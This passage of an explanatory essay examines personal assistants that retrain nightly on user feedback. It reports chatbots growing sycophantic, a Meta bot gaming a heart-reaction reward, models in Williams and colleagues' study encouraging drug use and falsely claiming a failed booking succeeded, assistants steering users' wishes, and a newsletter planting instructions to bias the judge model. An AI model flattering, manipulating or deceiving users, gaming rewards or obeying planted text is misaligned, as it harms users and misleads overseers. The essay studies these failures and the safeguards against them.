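The gains came from what the old student had learned about the user. When the old base model supplied the labels without its personal adapter, accuracy ended 10.6 to 15.0 points below the old student's. The transfer to Qwen3.5-4B took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of the battery. Retraining on the user's labels needed fewer passes, so it took only about 10 minutes and 5% of the battery, but it was possible only if the phone had kept those labels.

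Chen and colleagues also found that Heirloom tended to preserve the old student's wrong answers along with its right ones, while retraining corrected more of the errors. If the old student had learned to lock only the front door, it would label that as the right response to "lock up", and the new student would learn the same habit. The new labels would contain no sign that the habit began with a false accept, and if the phone had deleted the user's reactions, nobody could trace the habit back to it.

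The timing of the upgrade also matters. If it came a week after the user gave up meat, the old student might still favour beef and would pass that preference to the new student, whereas retraining on recent corrections would not. Adding those corrections to the transfer might help, but Chen and colleagues didn't try it. They also tested only one upgrade at a time, so it is unknown whether errors build up when each new student learns from the one before.

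## When the loop changes the user

Users can give up meat for reasons unrelated to the assistant, but what the assistant says and offers every day can also change them. The loop then trains on their changed reactions, so a student that learns from approval can raise its score either by serving the user better or by making approval easier to get. It can do the latter without a plan, just as Cursor's coding agent needed no plan to make invalid tool calls.

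### A mistaken belief

Suppose a user believes that setting the thermostat to 30 °C warms a cold room faster than setting it to 21 °C. With a simple on/off boiler, the room warms at the same rate either way, but at the higher setting it overshoots. When the user says "put it on 30 so it heats up quickly", the student can agree, or it can choose 21 and explain why. The user is friendly when the student agrees and curt when it explains, so the teacher labels agreement as good, and the next version of the student agrees more often. The user then grows more confident in the belief and responds to agreement in an even friendlier way.

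A small invented model shows how fast this can go. Let c be the user's confidence in the belief and p the share of occasions on which the student agrees. The user approves of agreement with probability c and of a correction with probability 1 − c, and the student trains only on approved attempts. As with other self-reinforcing errors, each round multiplies the odds:

p′ / (1 − p′) = [c / (1 − c)] · p / (1 − p)

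The user's confidence then moves halfway towards the share of agreement they now hear:

c′ = (c + p′) / 2

If the user starts out 60% sure and the student agrees half the time, after five rounds the student agrees 98% of the time and the user is 90% sure. If the user's confidence had stayed at 60%, the student would have agreed only 88% of the time.

A user who starts out 40% sure ends up 10% sure, because the same loop now favours the correction. The result also depends on how often the student agrees at first. If it agrees only 20% of the time, the user who was 60% sure is down to 33% after two rounds. The formulas don't include how boilers work. A real user has other evidence, such as a stuffy room an hour later, but may not connect it with the setting.

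### What happens when approval is the target

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

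The update had passed its automatic tests, and users in a small live trial liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive reactions. The trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so it was unlikely to reveal a problem that training on those ratings had helped to cause. How much the ratings contributed is unclear, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. A household has no expert testers, and the person best placed to object is the user whom the student flatters.

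Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, isolated the effect in a live test at Meta. They trained three versions of a chatbot, varying only the reward for a predicted "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply. The version trained with the strongest reward received 28% more hearts, an increase from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

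A chatbot trained to collect hearts from users began saying goodbye more often. People often leave a heart when a conversation ends, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of such replies rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and follow-up questions fell by about half. One high-scoring reply to a user's greeting began "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later, which had made hearts seem a sensible target, but that correlation didn't show what would happen once training rewarded the chatbot for collecting them.

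*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes another production chatbot, reports similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to give them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and rarely gave them for clarifying questions. Models trained to predict the ratings also relied too heavily on the user's mood earlier in the conversation. The developers stopped optimising for the ratings directly and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. Both chatbots learned from feedback pooled across many users.

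In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings came from other language models playing users who sometimes approved of harmful answers. The Llama model learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement, and to tell users that a failed booking had gone through.

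In one test by Williams and colleagues, only 2% of users in therapy-style conversations rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. Because the researchers designed some users to reward harm, the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would do so.

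They expected separate adapters for each user to make the problem worse, because a model trained on one susceptible person doesn't have to learn to identify susceptible users, as a shared model does. A user who rewards honest advice, on the other hand, would get a student trained only on those reactions. Personal training would therefore concentrate the harm on susceptible users, who are the least likely to complain about it.

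### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition under which training on a reward makes a model agree more with false beliefs. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If a model agrees with probability p before training, the change is

Δp = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / [p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀]

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over correcting answers, where r is the reward and β is how strongly training favors high-reward answers. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If β is small, this happens when agreeing answers have a higher average reward. If β is large, a few flattering answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even when correcting answers have a higher average reward.

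In the thermostat example, suppose the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting, and β is 1. A student that agreed 30% of the time before training will agree 54% of the time afterward. One that has learned how boilers work and agreed 1% of the time will rise only to 2.7%, because the factor p(1 − p) is tiny. That knowledge limits the change in a single round, but a nightly loop starts each round from the previous result, so five rounds would take the same student from 1% to 60%.

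Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the team generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Corrections scored higher on most questions, so selecting answers by reward doesn't inevitably increase agreement.

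Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person asks the question and rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief will rate answers according to that belief. They didn't test this. In a home, the person who makes the request is nearly always the one who reacts to the response.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three possible sources of sycophancy. It counted agreement as sycophancy only when the model validated something it should have questioned or corrected.

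| Possible source | Effect | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| People's choices between answers | The chosen answer was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in three datasets | The team trained no model on these choices |
| The judge's scoring guide | Inappropriate agreement was 39.9% with guides that stressed values such as supportiveness, and 36.9% with guides that stressed the opposite | One model with three billion weights, and values selected because they seemed likely to cause the effect |
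| A user profile placed just before the question | Inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 points on average across 14 models | Invented users and test questions |

People's choices have a weaker effect than it seems, because people often preferred agreeable answers most when agreement was appropriate. This preference also depended on who was choosing. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators for a dataset built to capture diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

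The scoring guides matter most for a nightly teacher. A language model wrote them from prompts that never mentioned sycophancy, but the guide for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The gap between opposite guides grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000 and showed no sign of levelling off. With 20 randomly chosen values instead, some effects were positive and others negative. A neutral guide produced 37.9% inappropriate agreement, so stressing the selected values added only about two points.

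The profile effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the profile's match with the user. The study put all of this personal information in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether storing it in an adapter's weights has the same effect.

These studies provide good evidence that approval can make a model more agreeable. None of them measured whether real users became more confident in a false belief, so the user's half of the thermostat loop remains an assumption.

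### Whose wishes count

Wishes are harder to handle than questions of fact, because a system can change a user's wishes without saying anything false. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her satisfaction may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

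A judge could go by Alice's earlier wishes. The strongest objection is lock-in, because people also change their minds for good reasons, and this judge would keep training the student to resist those changes. Going by earlier wishes also doesn't rule out harmful influence. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into a life he would come to hate.

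Judging the system by the user's later wishes respects the person who has to live with the result, but it also lets the system succeed by creating wishes that are easy to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. Over three steps the total is +100, compared with zero for leaving him alone. An assistant that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will therefore convert him. If only his final wishes count, converting him already scores higher after one step.

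The third possibility is to use the wishes that the user would endorse on reflection, a standard also mentioned in the snoozed alarm example. But someone has to decide whose reflection counts. Bob the believer might reflect at length and endorse his new views. A judge that dismissed them as the product of manipulation would be making a moral decision on his behalf, and it couldn't use the log to check whether that decision was right.

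Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either leaves room for undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious one allows only behaviour that every version of the user would prefer to having no assistant, which in Bob's case means doing nothing. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the system knows exactly what each version of the user wants, so the choice would be harder with real logs.

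A nightly loop that judges each attempt by the user's next reaction goes by what the user wants at that moment. Because each attempt gets credit only for that reaction, training does little to favour changing the user in ways that would bring better reactions weeks later. Carroll and colleagues point out that such a short horizon removes some kinds of influence but not the kind that works immediately. Their example is clickbait, and agreeing with the user about the thermostat would be another. A teacher that looks back over a month of dinners can tell a new vegetarian from someone who had a guest, but it may also reward the student for having talked Alice into fast food.

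### Why a stable loop can be a bad one

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model, it learns from outcomes that the old model helped to cause. If θ stands for a model's weights and D(θ) for the data that people produce while that model is in use, retraining works like this:

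θ_next = the weights with the lowest average loss on D(θ_now)

A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same weights. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is well behaved and people's behaviour changes only moderately when the model does. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might do better on the different data that it would produce.

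Their example of a biased coin also works for takeaways. Suppose a user left alone would order one on 60% of weekdays and 40% of weekend days. The assistant predicts these rates and makes suggestions to match, and each suggestion moves the real rate away from 50% by 0.3 times as far as the prediction is from 50%. The first weekday prediction is 60%, which raises the real rate to 63%. Retraining on that gives a prediction of 63%, then 63.9%, and so on. With μ for the user's original distance from 50% and ε for the strength of the influence, the prediction settles at

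0.5 + μ / (1 − ε) = 0.5 + 0.1 / 0.7 ≈ 64.3%

At that point it is exactly right, because the user now orders takeaway on 64.3% of weekdays. But the squared error would be lower still at

0.5 + μ / (1 − 2ε) = 0.5 + 0.1 / 0.4 = 75%

Predicting 75% would raise the real rate to 67.5%. The prediction would still be too high, but the user would have become easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, which fits a model to people's behaviour, from steering, which changes that behaviour. Neither 64.3% nor 75% reflects whether the user would rather cook.

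A stable point can even be the worst one available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which a model with a single weight θ has a true loss of

(γ/2 − εβ) · θ²

where ε is again the strength of the model's influence and γ and β are constants that describe the loss. With γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75, the true loss is −θ²/4, so the model does better the further θ is from zero. But each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and brings it closer to zero. Every step looks like an improvement on the latest data, and the process ends at the worst possible value.

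The thermostat model has two stable end states. In one, the user is certain of the false belief and the student always agrees. In the other, the user has given up the belief and the student always corrects it. The user approves of every answer in both states, so approval can't show which is better, and a log from one state contains no attempts from the other. Accurate predictions wouldn't identify the better state either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no feasible test could distinguish from the truth.

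Settling may be common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods for learning from a stream of data ends up at stable points, though nobody has shown that a nightly loop belongs to that class. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, however long people have lived with it. But if the system restores last year's adapter, a user who has grown surer about the thermostat over the year won't go back to being 60% sure.

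### Can an independent teacher refuse to reward flattery?

The teacher could still label the correction as good even if the user reacted curtly. It never interacts with the user, isn't rewarded for their approval and can probably explain how boilers work.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions and then showed each model an opposing answer with its reasoning. On average, the models gave up correct answers 45% of the time when a user presented the opposing answer as a rebuttal, but 31% of the time when they compared the two answers side by side as neutral judges. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 23.5% and 13.4%. Only GPT-4o mini gave up correct answers more often as a judge. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found a similar difference for moral judgements. Models criticised a person's actions more readily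 as outside evaluators than when replying to that person, and they softened further when told that the user had been feeling sad.

But a nightly teacher reads the user's reactions, so it isn't a neutral judge in this sense. In Kim and Khashabi's experiments, models abandoned correct answers 76% of the time when told "The answer should be C" with no reasoning. They were told this in conversation, and a teacher reading the same words in a log might resist them better. Repeated exposure could also matter. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that under direct questioning, models' agreement with the user's opinion rose from 22% to 71% over a conversation. A teacher that starts afresh every night avoids that build-up, unless it keeps a profile of the user.

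One option is to hide the user's reaction from the teacher. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used a judge that didn't know which of two answers people had preferred. The judge rated how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's view was true, false or unverifiable. A teacher could assess the thermostat claim this way, but it would need the user's reaction to assess a lamp setting. It would therefore first have to separate claims from tastes, and a remark such as "I work better on five hours' sleep" is partly both.

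The teacher's instructions can also undo its independence. If they tell it to judge by what this user would approve of, they tell it to reward flattery whenever the user likes being flattered. Shapira and colleagues propose a precise remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing with a false belief:

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the thermostat example λ is 1, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing. But the teacher would have to detect both the agreement and the falsehood reliably, or the student could learn to exploit its errors. Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some of their settings, but in others the trained model turned to subtler manipulation.

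Even a teacher that does all this well can protect Alice only from false claims. If months of suggestions have made her prefer fast food, her recent reactions will all support ordering it, and no fact about nutrition determines how much she should care about her health. The teacher could compare her requests with what she said before she had the assistant, but then it would be holding her to her earlier wishes.

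## Safeguards and what each can catch

Several safeguards can catch the more obvious failures, such as a student model that responds to "lock up" by locking only the front door because nobody complains. But no safeguard can determine which of Alice's wishes should count.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge the student can't alter | A judge that gets worse along with the student | Mistakes the judge made from the start | A second model to store and run |
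| Abstention on unclear cases | Silence or vague thanks taken as approval | Clear approval from a user who is mistaken | Fewer lessons |
| Outcomes checked outside the conversation | Failures the user didn't notice | Whether the user wanted that outcome | A sensor or check for each kind of task |
| Several different judges | Mistakes that only one judge makes | Mistakes they all make | More computing and fewer lessons |
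| A limit on each update | Sudden damage from one night's training | Slow growth of a small error | Slower learning when the user really changes |
| A fixed test before release | Loss of the skills in the test | Other skills, and small declines | Test requests with up-to-date answers |
| Rollback to an earlier adapter | Damage that somebody has noticed | Bad lessons still in storage, and harm already done | Good lessons learned since then |

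### Keeping bad lessons out

Freezing the judge protects it from the student. Kongsilp's first frozen judge judged 82.6% of 302 recorded reactions correctly on day 0 and 82.8% on day 14. The approach also takes little compute, since building all three versions of the judge took about eight GPU-hours. But a frozen judge keeps its blind spots, as the polite give-ups showed, and a student can learn to exploit them.

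A teacher that runs on a provider's servers stays frozen only until the provider changes it. Liu recommends recording the judge's version, using judges from at least two model families and repeating a reference test every month. The change in GPT-4o that prompted this advice may have been a technical fault, which a monthly test would also catch.

Kongsilp's fixed-rule judge accepted only explicit praise and abstained otherwise. It never misread that praise, so no failures got through. But abstaining so often left its five students with at most seven lessons each in two weeks, and two of them still scored between 14 and 19 on day 14, little or no better than students that never trained. Abstention also can't help when a verdict is clear but mistaken, like the sincere thanks from customers whose requests had failed.

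A check outside the conversation can catch those failures. For "lock up", it could be a sensor on the back door. In Kongsilp's simulations, the only student that kept its gains for a year learned from such a check, the shop's own score. But a sensor can't show whether the user wanted the door locked while someone was still in the garden. Correct outcomes also didn't stop the customer-service students from losing skills they never practised.

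Using several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three judges wrongly accepts 10% of failures. If their mistakes are independent, all three accept only 1 failure in 1,000. If half of each judge's false accepts come from a blind spot that all three share, all three still accept about 5% of failures. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* that different language models often make highly correlated errors, so the second case is probably closer to reality.

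Requiring all the judges to agree also discards good lessons. Three independent judges that each accept 90% of successes would unanimously accept only 73% of them. A better panel would use different kinds of evidence, such as a door sensor and a model that reads the user's reaction, instead of relying on three models that read the same log.

### Limiting the damage after training

Kongsilp's limit of 40 training steps a night didn't prevent the first-night collapses, and gentler updates didn't prevent the slower decline of self-judging students.

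A limit also needs a fixed reference point. If the student may change its answers to up to 2% of a set of old requests each night, every answer could be different after 50 nights. Comparing each new version with one the user approved in January would prevent this, but could also stop the student from learning that the user has since become vegetarian.

A fixed test before release would have caught those collapses, which showed up in Kongsilp's exam the next morning, but each student used its new adapter that day regardless of its score. A system that kept the previous adapter after a large drop in score would have lost one night's training instead of the whole run.

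Small declines are harder to detect. With 50 pass-or-fail tasks, a measured success rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reusing the same tasks makes two versions of the model easier to compare, but it doesn't measure how they handle other requests. A test of "lock up" will catch a model that leaves the back door unlocked only if the test's author thought to check that door. The test also has to run on simulated devices so that it doesn't operate the real locks. If a test still counts beef as the correct choice for dinner, it will block a student model that has correctly learned to account for a vegetarian.

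The judge needs testing too. Shopify deliberately makes one behaviour worse and checks that the corresponding score falls. A home system could similarly add a few known failures to the log and check that the teacher rejects them.

Rollback restores the old weights, but it can't take back a sent email or make the user less sure about the thermostat. The system also has to remove the bad lessons from storage, or replay will teach the same mistakes again. If the teacher accepted the first bad "lock up" on 1 March and the user discovers the problem on 21 March, going back to February's adapter discards three weeks of good lessons unless the system rechecks them and trains on the ones that pass.

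### Random checks with the user

To estimate how many wrong lessons still get through, the system can pick lessons at random and ask the user about them. It could ask, for example, "On Tuesday you said 'lock up' and I locked only the front door. Was that right?" The question has to state what happened, because a user who never noticed that the back door was unlocked would otherwise approve the mistake again.

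If a share e of the lessons is wrong, the chance that n random checks miss every wrong one is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If 5% of the lessons are wrong, the chance that a user checks 60 and finds no mistakes is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So if the user finds none, the true share of wrong lessons is probably below 5%. It could still easily be 1%, because 60 checks would then find no wrong lessons 55% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 checks.

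At two checks a day, 60 checks take a month, which is too slow to prevent an early collapse. The system should therefore check every lesson at first. Kongsilp's students with frozen judges had at most six lessons on the first night, so answering six questions would have been little work to avoid a collapse.

The sample should also include attempts that the teacher rejected or left unlabelled, because checking only lessons can't reveal which good attempts the teacher discards. The checks measure agreement with the user, so they can miss errors that the user shares. For example, a user who mistakenly believes that a higher thermostat setting warms a room faster will mark the student as correct when it agrees.

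### Correcting for the teacher's known errors

The same checks can measure how often the teacher makes each kind of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of good attempts that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad attempts that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend using these two numbers in a correction that statisticians developed for imperfect screening tests:

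true rate = (observed yes rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the teacher passes 50% of attempts, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The true success rate is then 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. Out of 100 attempts, 43 are good and the teacher passes 39 of them. It also passes 11 of the 57 bad ones, which makes 50 in total. The correction gives a better estimate of the student's performance, but it doesn't identify those 11 bad attempts, so it can't remove them from the training data.

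The formula still works when the student gets better or worse, provided that the teacher's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They may not, because a student's mistakes can become more convincing. Suppose the student's true success rate falls from 43% to 35% while the teacher's specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The teacher now passes 0.9 × 35% of attempts correctly and 0.4 × 65% wrongly, or 57.5% in total. With the old specificity, the formula gives

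(0.575 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 ≈ 54%

The student got worse by eight points, but the uncorrected figure rose by 7.5 and the corrected figure rose by 11, so the correction exaggerated the false improvement.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem with real models. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions from two smaller models. The formula's denominator, which measures how well the judge separates right from wrong answers, was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. In one comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A student model also changes between February and March, so the teacher's error rates on it need to be rechecked over time.

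Those checks take a lot of human work. In an example from Lee and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and 30% of answers passed, narrowing the 95% confidence interval to ten percentage points takes about 200 human-checked answers, even with unlimited labels from the model. For the household teacher above, 60 random checks give a corrected estimate with a margin of error of about 13 points. The user's 60 answers alone give a margin of about 12.5 points, so the correction doesn't help at that scale.

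### Combining a few checks with many labels

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same answers. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives its formula, which for the nightly loop becomes

estimate = λ · (teacher's average on unchecked attempts) + average of (user's label − λ · teacher's label) on checked attempts

A good attempt counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, and λ sets the weight of the teacher's labels. For example, suppose λ is 1 and the teacher passes 50% of the unchecked attempts. If the teacher passes 55% of the checked attempts and the user passes 45% of them, the estimate is 50 + 45 − 55, or 40%. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the teacher is biased, because comparing the teacher's labels with the user's on the checked attempts corrects for the bias.

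With the best λ and plenty of labels from a teacher with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, 60 checks are about as informative as 115 would be without the teacher's labels. But if the teacher agrees with the user only 60% of the time on evenly balanced choices, roughly how well general models predicted individual tastes, the 60 checks are only about as informative as 62. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) similarly found that a standard version of the method helped only marginally when models' preferences correlated weakly with people's.

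The system can also choose more carefully which answers people check. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted answers into ten bands by a judge's score and had people check the same share of each band. In their main tests, the best simple correction then reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Checking fewer of the answers the judge is confident about can save more checks, but it can also backfire, because a judge can be confident and wrong. Kongsilp's second judge, for example, was confidently wrong about answers that politely gave up.

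After each answer, newer methods select what to check next. The method by Gao, Hu and colleagues concentrates checks on cases where the human label is hard to predict, and lets people stop once the estimate is precise enough. On pooled choices from Chatbot Arena, it needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten points wide, compared with 1,100 for the next best method. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) divides one budget between human labels and several models with different prices and accuracies.

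At two checks a day, 870 labels would take over 14 months. Gao, Hu and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that all cases come from one unchanging source, but a student that trains every night keeps changing. In a home, such methods would be more useful for choosing which of each night's attempts to ask about than for producing a precise success rate.

### Keeping the log at home

The strongest teachers run in data centres, so using one means sending it the log. Liu and colleagues, who built the LOCAL system, point out that the records most useful for training, such as corrections, repeated preferences and abandoned plans, are also private. Sending them to a remote trainer weakens one of the main reasons for running a model at home. The log may also contain the words of guests who never agreed to have them recorded or sent.

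Kongsilp's design sends nothing out of the home, because a small judge trained in advance by the large teacher can read the user's reactions there. On held-out reactions, the third version of the judge recognised 44% of the approvals that the teacher had found. Kongsilp accepted some of that loss by setting the judge's thresholds to keep false accepts at about 3%. A household that keeps its log private this way would get fewer than half as many lessons as it would if the teacher read the same reactions.

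A compromise is to judge most attempts at home and send only the difficult ones to a remote teacher. If 5% of 30 daily requests are difficult, the teacher still receives about 550 attempts a year, and unusual requests may reveal the most about a person. Removing names offers limited protection, since the times of requests can show when the house is empty. It can also remove evidence needed to judge an attempt, since without any mention of the guest, the salad looks like a change of taste.

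A model with 32 billion weights needs about 16 GB at four bits per weight, so a teacher as large as Kongsilp's could run overnight on a 24 GB graphics card while the student is unloaded. A phone doesn't have enough memory for that. Wherever the teacher runs, some safeguards also create a privacy risk of their own, because audits, retraining and rollback require the household to keep old logs and adapters.

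### Misleading text in the log

A log can contain text that neither the user nor the student wrote, such as emails, web pages and calendar invitations. Language models don't reliably separate the material they are judging from the instructions they should follow. Suppose the user asks for a summary of a shop's newsletter, and the shop has included a sentence telling AI systems that it is the user's favourite. A teacher influenced by that sentence could approve an attempt that recommends the shop, or write a correction that does.

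If a newsletter misleads the teacher into favoring a shop, the effect goes beyond the one bad answer a chatbot would give. Training puts that preference into the student's weights, where it can affect other requests and remains after the user deletes the newsletter. This can happen without an attacker, because an enthusiastic product description could make a poor purchase look like a good one.

One defence is to limit what the judge reads. Kongsilp's frozen judge isn't given the attempt, so text on a product page can't reach it unless the user repeats it. But the judge then can't detect failures that the user missed. Giving it simple facts from trusted devices, such as "back door: unlocked", is a safer way to check for those failures than giving it free text. If the teacher has to read outside text, the log should record the source of each passage, and the system can hold back any lesson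 that depends on such a passage until the user confirms it. Adding more model judges helps less, since the same sentence may mislead all of them.

### What EU law requires

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loop. A student that trains on its own attempts every night is a clear example. Article 15(5) requires protection against attacks, including, where appropriate, attempts to manipulate the training data. That could cover text planted in a newsletter.

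Neither rule applies yet. The rules for many high-risk systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most of the technical standards for high-risk systems were still being developed in October 2026.

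An ordinary personal assistant would probably fall outside the rule. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan among its examples of high-risk uses, but not dimming lights or ordering dinner. An assistant could still count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment. An assistant that chooses a thermostat setting is unlikely to qualify, but one that controls a boiler's emergency shut-off might.

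The way a provider markets an assistant could make it high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the purpose the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the assistant counts as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are a draft and won't be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

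How the judge interprets reactions could also matter, because the Commission's list includes emotion recognition. The Act defines this as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, so interpreting a typed "thanks" wouldn't qualify, but detecting annoyance in the user's voice might.
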